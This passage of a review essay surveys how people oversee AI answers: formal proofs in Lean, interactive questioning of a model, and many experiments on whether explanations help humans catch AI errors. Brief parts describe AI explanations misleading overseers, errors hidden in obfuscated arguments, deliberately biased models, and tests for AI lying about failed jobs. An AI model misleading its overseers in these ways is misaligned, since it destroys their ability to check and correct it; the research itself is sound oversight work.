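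An ordinary explanation of what each definition includes and leaves out could help an overseer compare the formal statement with what they wanted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formal mathematics, puts the original statements beside the Lean versions so that readers can compare them. According to a notice on the site, people still need to verify that the two match. An AI that explains its own definitions could mislead the overseer, much as it could with a prose proof, but the overseer has far less to check.

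The other reason to want an explanation is to understand the result. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. According to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai, 2026), they describe famous problems as landmarks. Whoever solved one had usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

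OpenAI explained the idea behind its Navier–Stokes proof by describing a spinning vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks so that its energy stays finite. Readers can learn something from this description, but they could never confirm the theorem from it. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people can follow.

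In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already thousands of pages long, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

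The Yang–Mills case suggests that this dispute matters even to an overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer. The committee noticed that the first theorem was too weak because its members knew the theory well. If mathematicians stopped learning why results are true, fewer of them could tell whether a formal statement matches the intended claim.

### Checking a claim by questioning the AI

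Most arguments from AI systems come without a formal proof, but the overseer can often ask questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) borrow an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power. Their goal, which they call verifiability without transparency, is for a person to be able to decide whether to accept a claim without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it reached the answer.

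As in consultancy, a single AI defends a single claim, but here its persuasiveness doesn't affect the decision. The person chooses what to check, the AI supplies the details, and each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or if the rounds run out.

The guarantee has three conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false. For each check, there must be a known limit on how often a false claim can pass, whatever the AI answers. There must also be a known limit on how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, an error level chosen beforehand. If the claim is true and there are enough rounds to reach the threshold, the chance of accepting it is at least

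(c₁ × h₁) × (c₂ × h₂) × … × (c_T × h_T),

where T is the number of rounds allowed, c is the chance that the AI responds adequately in a given round, and h is the chance that the person then checks correctly.

One suitable check applies to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose an AI says that A times B equals C. The overseer picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For 100-by-100 matrices, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes a million multiplications, while one check takes at most 30,000.

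Now suppose the overseer makes a mistake in at most 5% of checks. A wrong table passes a single check at most 55% of the time, because either the check misses the error or the overseer slips. A right table passes at least 95% of the time. Requiring more checks gives:

| Checks the answer must pass | Chance of accepting a wrong answer, at most | Chance of accepting a right answer, at least |
|---|---|---|
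| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 60% |

Adding checks makes a reviewer less likely to accept a wrong answer but more likely to reject a right one. Splitting a review into small checks can still help, because a person may do five easy checks more reliably than one exhausting one. In a similar matrix example, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc show that five small checks can meet the targets for both kinds of error when direct multiplication with the same total effort cannot, though they had to assume how demanding each task is for a person.

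The method saves work only if a random check is likely to expose an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also discuss a conference schedule with J requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check has only a 1/J chance of finding the problem. With 200 requirements, the organiser would need about 600 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many as it would take to check every requirement once. Obfuscated arguments, in which errors are hidden among many sound steps, pose the same difficulty.

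Nobody has yet tested the procedure on people. In simulations, one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend. The simulations did not measure how reliably a tired person would carry out the checks.

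### Questions with no formal statement

Suppose an AI recommends that a city close two small hospitals and build a large one. The overseer has to decide whether the plan is wise, and nobody knows how to write "this plan is wise" in Lean. If someone tried, people would argue about whether the definition was right. The overseer can't quickly test the plan either, because the results will arrive years after the decision. Whether an AI system's aims are acceptable is a similar question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's model excludes statements without a definite truth value.

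One reply is that such questions have parts that people or computers can check. For the hospital plan, they could check that the budget adds up, that the predicted ambulance times follow from the road data and that the new building has enough beds for the forecast number of patients. Any failure would be a reason to send the plan back. But even if the plan passed every check, the city would still have to weigh longer journeys for some patients against better care for others. Someone would also have to notice if the checks had left out an important question, such as how many nurses would resign.

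AI systems that do scientific research are a favourable test of this reply, because other people can in principle inspect their code, data and results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 such systems, mostly for research in computing. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had a reported method for checking that a finding was new. Nine systems could repeat the whole research cycle without a person, but seven of them only re-ran it mechanically. The developers of another claimed a check that no outsider had confirmed. The one system with an externally validated check was older than today's language-model agents.

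Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. The sample is small, and they advise treating some of the figures as rough, especially the one for novelty, because two readers agreed less often on it. Part of the gap comes from habit, since developers could already publish seeds and records. Doing so would make a result easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't show that the comparison behind the result was fair or that the system hadn't picked the best of many attempts.

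Physical experiments don't always settle the matter either. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reportedly made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny of how it had identified them showed that its success depended on trustworthy measurements. Leaving the judgement to another AI may not help, since ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the chemistry system's correct results from its flawed ones.

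The clearest successes Ding and colleagues describe had an automatic check built in. FunSearch, which looks for new mathematical constructions, runs every program its language model proposes and scores the result. AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only methods that are algebraically valid. In both cases, people had a precise test for the whole question before the AI began. These systems show how valuable a good test is, but not that people can break an open-ended question into parts that can be tested equally well.

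Developers can test whether a system deletes files it should keep or lies about a failed job, and any failure tells them something about its aims. Passing shows only that the system behaved well in the situations somebody thought to test. Proving that it would behave well in all other situations would require a specification of acceptable aims, which nobody has written.

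## When checking an explanation is easier than doing the task

Few AI answers come with a proof or a precise test, so the overseer usually has to judge the explanation itself. The cost-benefit account holds that explanations help when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task, but on the verification account, most explanations don't help the overseer tell whether the answer is right, however quick they are to read.

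### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Adding an explanation to an AI answer improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) across 7,706 participants. In a recent experiment on used-car prices, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so on that scale the average explanation would add about one point. People with both an answer and an explanation outperformed people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the answer.

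Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded each experiment's risk of bias, which rises if, for instance, the researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Explanations could still help a lot on some tasks, even if the average effect is small. Results varied more than chance would produce, but five of the 68 comparisons caused most of the extra variation. Removing them raised the average only to 0.10, so those five can't all have been large benefits. Haag also compared explanations based on features, on similar examples and on what would have changed the AI's answer, and found no reliable difference between the three. Haag suspects that the fit between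 explanation and task matters more than the type, but the analysis couldn't cover this because too few experiments reported whether their explanations were valid. It also left out task difficulty, and the three types don't include the free-form reasoning of language models.

### What a check costs and what it settles

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between difficulty that comes from effort, as in a large maze, and difficulty that comes from ambiguity, as in a hard biography. They argue that the difficulty of many real tasks is closer to ambiguity. For example, reading medical images is about equally complex from one patient to the next, but some diagnoses are much less clear.

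Their distinction can apply to checking the explanation as well as to doing the task. Checks vary in how much effort they take and in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The account that follows combines the two rival views, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Decisiveness is easy to put into numbers. Let s be the chance that the explanation of a right answer passes the overseer's check, and f the chance that the explanation of a wrong answer passes. A perfect check has s = 1 and f = 0, and a useless one has s = f. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. Compared with accepting everything, an overseer who accepts only what passes improves their accuracy by

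(1 − p)·(1 − f) − p·(1 − s),

which is the share of answers where they catch an error minus the share where they reject a right answer.

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a perfect check adds 20 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose instead that explanations look convincing for 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, an overseer who rejects those with unconvincing explanations catches six errors but throws out 16 right answers. They would do better to ignore the explanations, even if reading them took no time.

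The improvement in accuracy is also the term q − p in the cost-benefit inequality, (q − p)·v > c. The maze experiments mostly varied the effort c and the biography experiment varied q − p, which is why their results can both hold. Four examples show how cost and decisiveness can combine:

| Explanation | Cost of checking | How decisive the check is | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path through a large maze | Low | High, since a wrong path crosses a wall | People check it and catch errors |
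| Highlighted words in an ambiguous biography | Low | Low, since the words fit two professions | People look but learn little |
| Long proof written in prose | High | High, if the reader can follow every step | People check it only when a lot is at stake |
| Reasoning behind a ten-year economic forecast | High | Low, since sound reasoning can precede a wrong forecast | People trust it or ignore it |

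On this account, making a task harder can raise or lower the value of an explanation. An easy, decisive check becomes more valuable when only finding the answer gets harder, but the explanation may become worthless if the added difficulty also makes the check less decisive.

Like the cost-benefit account, this one can fit almost any result unless researchers measure its quantities in advance. In most of the experiments below, researchers didn't do this, so the results' fit with the account is only suggestive evidence for it.

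### Two kinds of reasoning question

Questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, typically give a short argument and ask what follows from it or what would weaken it. One experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gave 80 students ten difficult questions of this kind, along with answers from ChatGPT-5, of which six were right and four wrong. The students saw the answers in one of four forms:

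| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations were worth 24 points, far more than Haag's average. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. People with these explanations also did better than the AI's 60%, but there was no unaided group, so we can't tell whether this was synergy.

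The account can explain this result. The question and all its possible answers fit on a page, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. An explanation of a wrong answer must contain a misreading, which a careful reader may notice. But people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, and each group had only 20 people. With only four wrong answers, one unusually weak explanation could have produced most of the improvement in correcting errors.

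In a companion experiment, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes. The 20 students who worked alone got 24.6% right. Groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. People with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors.

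This result fits the account less well. A reader told that each row gains one triangle can test that rule on the two complete rows in a few seconds, and the test seems fairly decisive. The researchers suggest that turning words into shapes takes extra mental effort. The explanations may also have been poor. They came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles until the researchers told it how many there were. The two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered.

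An older experiment suggests that the quality of the explanation matters. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested three sets of questions with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The LSAT experiment took its expert explanations from the 2021 study, and they again helped much less than the AI-written ones. The improvement in 2026 may therefore come more from better explanations than from anything special about LSAT questions.

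Correcting spelling and grammar seems closer to the maze, since a fluent speaker can often check the stated reason for a correction against the sentence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* included an experiment on this kind of task with 210 people. Full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones did, and partial ones reduced it more than no explanation.

### Cues that fit either answer

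People are bad at telling whether a short text came from a person or an AI. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and GPT-5.4 rewrites of the same posts. People who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. Other volunteers also saw an explanation, which was a short list of features to look for, with no verdict. Explanations from an ordinary language model raised accuracy to 51.2%, and those from the best of four other comparison methods raised it to 55.2%.

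One AI-written post about a new job included the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal and emotional language, which suggests a person. The reader can find the phrase immediately, but finding it doesn't show whether an AI or a person wrote the post.

Shu and colleagues then trained a language model to write more useful explanations. They collected 21,263 decisions from people who had seen ordinary explanations, and used them to build a program that predicts how a reader will judge a text after seeing an explanation. They rewarded the model more when the program predicted that a reader was more likely to be right. With the resulting explanations, new participants were right 63.8% of the time. When the task was to guess an American politician's party from a speech, the same method raised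 accuracy to 61.7%, compared with 50.7% for people who saw only the speech.

Preferences were a poor substitute for decisions in this training. A model trained on nearly 19,000 choices between pairs of explanations did little better than chance, as did other comparison methods.

Readers may have improved by taking a hint from the new explanations, without becoming able to check anything. For posts written by an AI, 81.4% of these explanations pointed to features that people associate with AI writing, compared with fewer than 40% under any other method. No group saw the AI's verdict alone, so the experiment didn't measure what the explanations added beyond the verdict. A language model that judged similar posts with ordinary explanations was right 76.4% of the time, so people might have done even better by following its verdict.

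If an explanation contains nothing that separates right answers from wrong ones, better writing shouldn't help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. Neutral ones made people follow the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that this happened at least as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The extremely persuasive ones mostly slowed people down.

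People can also think a cue shows whether an AI is right when it doesn't, as participants did in the used-car experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that assessed each car's photographs and technical details separately before giving an overall verdict. Some participants saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement didn't indicate whether to trust the verdict.

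People treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, even though both came from the same model and could easily share a mistake. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the share of wrong verdicts that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. An overseer's willingness to act on a check depends on how decisive it seems, and the way a system presents its answer can change how decisive the check seems without making it any better.

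### Evidence and argument

An AI can help someone check a factual claim by finding relevant sources or by arguing that the claim is true or false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared how quickly and accurately people checked claims with each kind of help. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool people. One group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and another saw ChatGPT's verdict and reasons, based on the same paragraphs.

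| | Claim alone | Wikipedia paragraphs | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | not compared | 2.53 | 1.01 |

The explanation saved a minute and a half per claim, but people spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they weren't checking very hard. Overall accuracy was similar only because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time. If people responded the same way to other systems, they would be more accurate with explanations than with paragraphs only if the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. That threshold is very rough because each group had only 16 people.

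Neither of two attempts to combine the strengths of the paragraphs and the explanation made people more accurate than the paragraphs alone. One showed people arguments for and against the claim, which reduced overreliance, and the other showed the paragraphs and the explanation together.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated the parts of an explanation more finely. People checked sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and different groups saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and less accurate (60.5%) than unaided people.

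Search results with selected quotations raised raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's verdict, which raters didn't see, was right (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict brought accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two full explanations for opposite verdicts, much like a single round of debate, neither helped nor hurt.

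The quotations replaced the AI's answer here, so their effect isn't quite the worth of an explanation as defined earlier. But people were significantly more accurate with the quotations than with only the AI's verdict and confidence. Jain and colleagues also achieved synergy by letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and giving the others to people with quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

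In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped with the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. This fits the account if practised raters could easily find good evidence themselves, because the AI's quotations would then save them little effort.

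Whether an explanation is evidence or argument seems to matter less than whether the overseer can compare it with something the AI did not write, and whether that comparison bears on the point in doubt. The LSAT explanations were arguments, and they helped a great deal. Readers could check them against the original argument, as a fact-checker can check a claim against its source. The highlights in the biography experiment were genuine quotations from the text, but they did not help with the ambiguous cases. Someone predicting a student's results has only the table they have already read.

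Two larger projects gave people several possible answers with a short argument for each. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, from science problems to spotting deception. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

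Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not rise on questions about deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was deceiving, so answering them did not bring people closer to a verdict.

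In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and plans that an AI agent might carry out. Without help, groups of three raters gave the right answer on 36.7% of the items that the AI got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when raters saw up to three of the AI's candidate answers with reasons, even though the candidates appeared in random order and without the AI's confidence. Accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%, when the task was broken into parts using a different model. Because the comparison is with no help at all, the answers may have lowered accuracy more than the reasons did.

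The effect also varied widely by task. Candidate answers raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions, for which the assistant had written its reasons without being able to search for sources. Seeing candidate answers also reduced raters' accuracy at recognising unsafe plans from 89.7% to 81.2%.

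## Whether experts and novices get different value from explanations

The same case can be easy for one overseer and impossible for another. On a chest X-ray, a partly collapsed lung may appear only as a faint line near the ribs. A radiologist will usually notice the line without help. An emergency doctor may miss it but recognise it once the AI's arrow points to it, while a lawyer who looks where the arrow points will see only a grey smudge. Because the image, the AI's answer and the arrow are the same for all three people, comparing them shows how difficulty changes the worth of an explanation.

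Novices might gain the most from explanations because they have the most to learn. An expert who already rejects nine out of ten wrong answers without an explanation can catch only one more with one. But experts might instead gain the most, as Fok and Weld's theory suggests, because only they know enough to check what the AI has supplied.

Both predictions could be right for different levels of knowledge. If we apply the three-part claim to people instead of tasks, explanations should help most for people with a middle level of knowledge, like the emergency doctor. An experiment with only two groups could support either prediction, depending on how much each group knows. In medical experiments, the "non-experts" are usually trainees or doctors from another specialty, so they are closer to the emergency doctor than to the lawyer.

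### Arrows on X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight cases with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. For half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray also marked the area that had led to the diagnosis. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though a radiologist on the research team had prepared all of it.

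The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66% among the non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.41% among the radiologists (p = .120). Only the first result is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the non-radiologists gained more. The gains differ by only about two points, and the p-values imply that chance could easily produce a difference that large. The analysis also covered only six of the eight cases.

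The radiologists may have had too little room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other doctors. On the case that doctors found hardest, the arrows seem to have helped the radiologists much more than on the other cases. We would expect this if how hard a case is for the individual doctor matters more than their profession, although it is only one case.

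All the advice was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted doctors as accurate if they agreed with it. The experiment therefore measured only how often people accept right answers (the rate a in the accuracy formula). The result would have been the same if the arrows had only made doctors more compliant, without helping them see anything.

*Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment by the same group, used the same X-rays without arrows and included some wrong advice. Among the non-radiologists, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and 17% rejected all of the wrong advice. Expertise clearly helped, but 28% of the radiologists were still wrong every time, while another 28% rejected all of the wrong advice. These figures don't show whether an explanation would help doctors resist wrong advice.

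### Explanations that exposed a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. They gave descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's condition. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

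A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. Jabbour and colleagues also built deliberately biased models, one of which predicted that patients aged 80 or over were very likely to have pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points is not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have done nothing or may have undone more than half of the damage, but they probably didn't undo all of it.

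The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, a sign of age. Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, so a heatmap that highlights the bones should look suspicious. But to act on it, they also have to understand that the colours show what the AI based its answer on, and that an answer based on bones is unreliable. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

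An overseer may therefore need to know something about AI as well as about the task, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment with arrows, doctors who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more accurate, but they received only correct advice. A recent review of medical experiments, discussed below, cites one study in which knowledge of AI made no difference to performance and another in which it made performance worse.

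The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had professional training and saw explanations that exposed the AI's flaw, but they still did worse than they had without any AI. This counts against the simplest version of the prediction that experts gain most, although the study did not compare experts with novices. Radiologists might have done better.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, kept to ordinary people and varied the task instead. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final one. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and the others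 also saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- Feature importance shows which facts matter most to the model in general.
- Feature contribution shows how far each fact pushed this particular prediction one way or the other.
- Nearest neighbours are similar past cases.
- Counterfactuals show what would have to be different for the AI to change its answer.

Wang and Yin measured whether people trusted the AI when it was right and distrusted it when it was wrong. According to *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), none of the four types of explanation helped people do this on the unfamiliar task, and two helped slightly on the familiar one. Explanations based on features did best, while counterfactuals, which many researchers consider closest to the way people explain decisions, did not seem to help. An extended version of Wang and Yin's study, *Effects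 of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that feature contribution still met more of the researchers' aims on familiar tasks when the underlying model was complex.

These results support the prediction that people need knowledge of the subject to benefit from an explanation. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, based mainly on a long criminal record, most people have some idea whether that is a good reason. Far fewer can say whether a certain elevation or soil type makes spruce more likely than fir.

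But the experiments used only one task about crime and one about forests. These tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity, and any of those differences could explain the result. The participants also weren't experts in criminal justice. They only felt that they knew more about crime than about forests, and people can be confident but wrong about what makes someone reoffend.

### When the reasons don't match what an expert knows

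People who know a subject tend to check an explanation against their own knowledge. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) asked people to classify examples themselves, then measured how much they trusted an AI with different explanations. It counted people who classified all four of their examples correctly as experts and those who got all four wrong as laypeople. Experts trusted the AI more when its explanation matched what they knew. Laypeople's trust tended to depend on whether the explanation was faithful to the model, though not all of these results were statistically significant.

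Radiologists reported something similar in interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an observation study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. The explanation they trusted most followed normal clinical reasoning. Another kind let these experts verify only part of the AI's answer, because they could check individual lesions and notice mistakes there but couldn't check how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage.

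Checking an explanation against what one already knows is sensible, but it can fail in two ways. An AI may give a familiar reason for a wrong answer, and an expert who recognises the reason may accept the answer. The AI may also reach a right answer through a pattern no expert knows, which will look like a mistake.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes the second problem. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Seeing the AI's suggestion changed their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and seeing it with an explanation changed them by 85. The explanation, a list of the facts that had most affected the AI's suggestion, therefore added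 no influence. Some doctors commented that the facts on the list didn't seem physiologically plausible.

Nagendran and colleagues point out that much of an AI's strength comes from finding patterns that clinicians can't see, and that an honest explanation of such a pattern probably won't persuade them. Experts sometimes accept unfamiliar ideas from an AI, as chess grandmasters have from AlphaZero, but a doctor choosing a dose can't test a suggestion by playing it out as a chess player can. There is also no agreed best dose for these patients, so the experiment couldn't show whether the doctors were right not to be swayed by the explanations. Their years of experience had almost no correlation with how closely they followed the AI. Doctors who called the explanations useful didn't follow the explained suggestions more closely either.

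### Professionals who were no better at the task

Outside medicine, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Good praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" alone is not enough. After studying the guidelines with examples, each participant judged 20 pieces of praise without AI and 20 with each of four kinds of help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The table leaves out the condition that combined highlights and written reasoning.

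| What people saw | Tutors: right answers accepted | Tutors: wrong answers accepted | Online workers: right answers accepted | Online workers: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 79.4% | 66.0% | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| Answer and highlights | 79.8% | 65.4% | 90.1% | 79.2% |
| Answer and written reasoning | 84.4% | 75.0% | 88.5% | 79.7% |

The online workers overrelied on the AI more than the tutors did, while the tutors were more prone to underrelying on it. Because the AI was usually right, the workers' habit of following it helped their accuracy. When shown only the AI's answer, they were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the tutors. That gap could be chance, but the workers were significantly more accurate overall. Both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every AI answer.

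Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The change looks larger among the tutors, whose acceptance rose by 9 points for wrong answers and 5 points for right ones. The reasoning seems to have made them less sceptical without making them better at spotting errors. This reading is tentative because Chen and colleagues don't report testing whether the two groups responded differently. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, though explanations added several seconds to each decision.

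Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online workers 71.4%, so the tutors weren't experts at this task. They were also young, with an average age of 22. The experiment shows how people with professional experience behave, but not how explanations affect people who are better at the task. Even without seeing the AI's answer, both groups gave the same wrong answer as the AI on about half of the cases it got wrong. Those cases were hard for everyone, so reliance explains only part of the agreement with the AI's wrong answers.

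Recruiters show a similar lack of advantage. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments in which people checked 16 résumés against a list of requirements for a management job. The advice was right three-quarters of the time. Two of the experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from a colleague, one using 370 students and the other 242 people who worked in human resources:

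| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% correct | 72.7% correct | 57.6% correct |
| Human-resources employees | 68.2% correct | 71.4% correct | 55.9% correct |

The two groups were equally accurate without advice, and wrong advice misled them about equally. Wrong advice lowered accuracy much more than right advice raised it, so even advice that was right three times out of four gave almost no overall benefit. The employees averaged only about three years' experience, and everyone had just 45 seconds per résumé, which may have left little time to use any expertise.

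Cecil and colleagues then tested explanations on students only, because the two groups had behaved similarly. In one experiment, heatmaps coloured the words that most influenced the AI, and people had 60 seconds per résumé. The heatmaps did not significantly improve decisions when the advice was wrong. In a repeat without a time limit, people handled wrong advice slightly worse with heatmaps, though the difference could be chance. The last experiment replaced the heatmaps with a bar for each job requirement, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The bars didn't improve accuracy, even though a row of green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable" should reveal a mistake. They also made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

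These results show that an explanation may fail even when people have a clear list of criteria, unlimited time and a document to search for evidence. No recruiters took part in the experiments on explanations, so the results don't show how explanations would affect experienced recruiters.

### The medical experiments together

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Seventeen compared how much AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts. Nine found similar effects in both groups, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts.

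This is only weak support for the prediction that novices gain most, because most of these studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, and so measure the effect of the answer and any explanation together. A trainee who copies a good AI's answers will improve more than a specialist who was already nearly as good as the AI, even if neither reads an explanation. The count of studies also doesn't show how large the gains were. The nine studies that found similar effects include two that the review describes elsewhere as finding no improvement from AI, so "similar" sometimes means that neither group gained.

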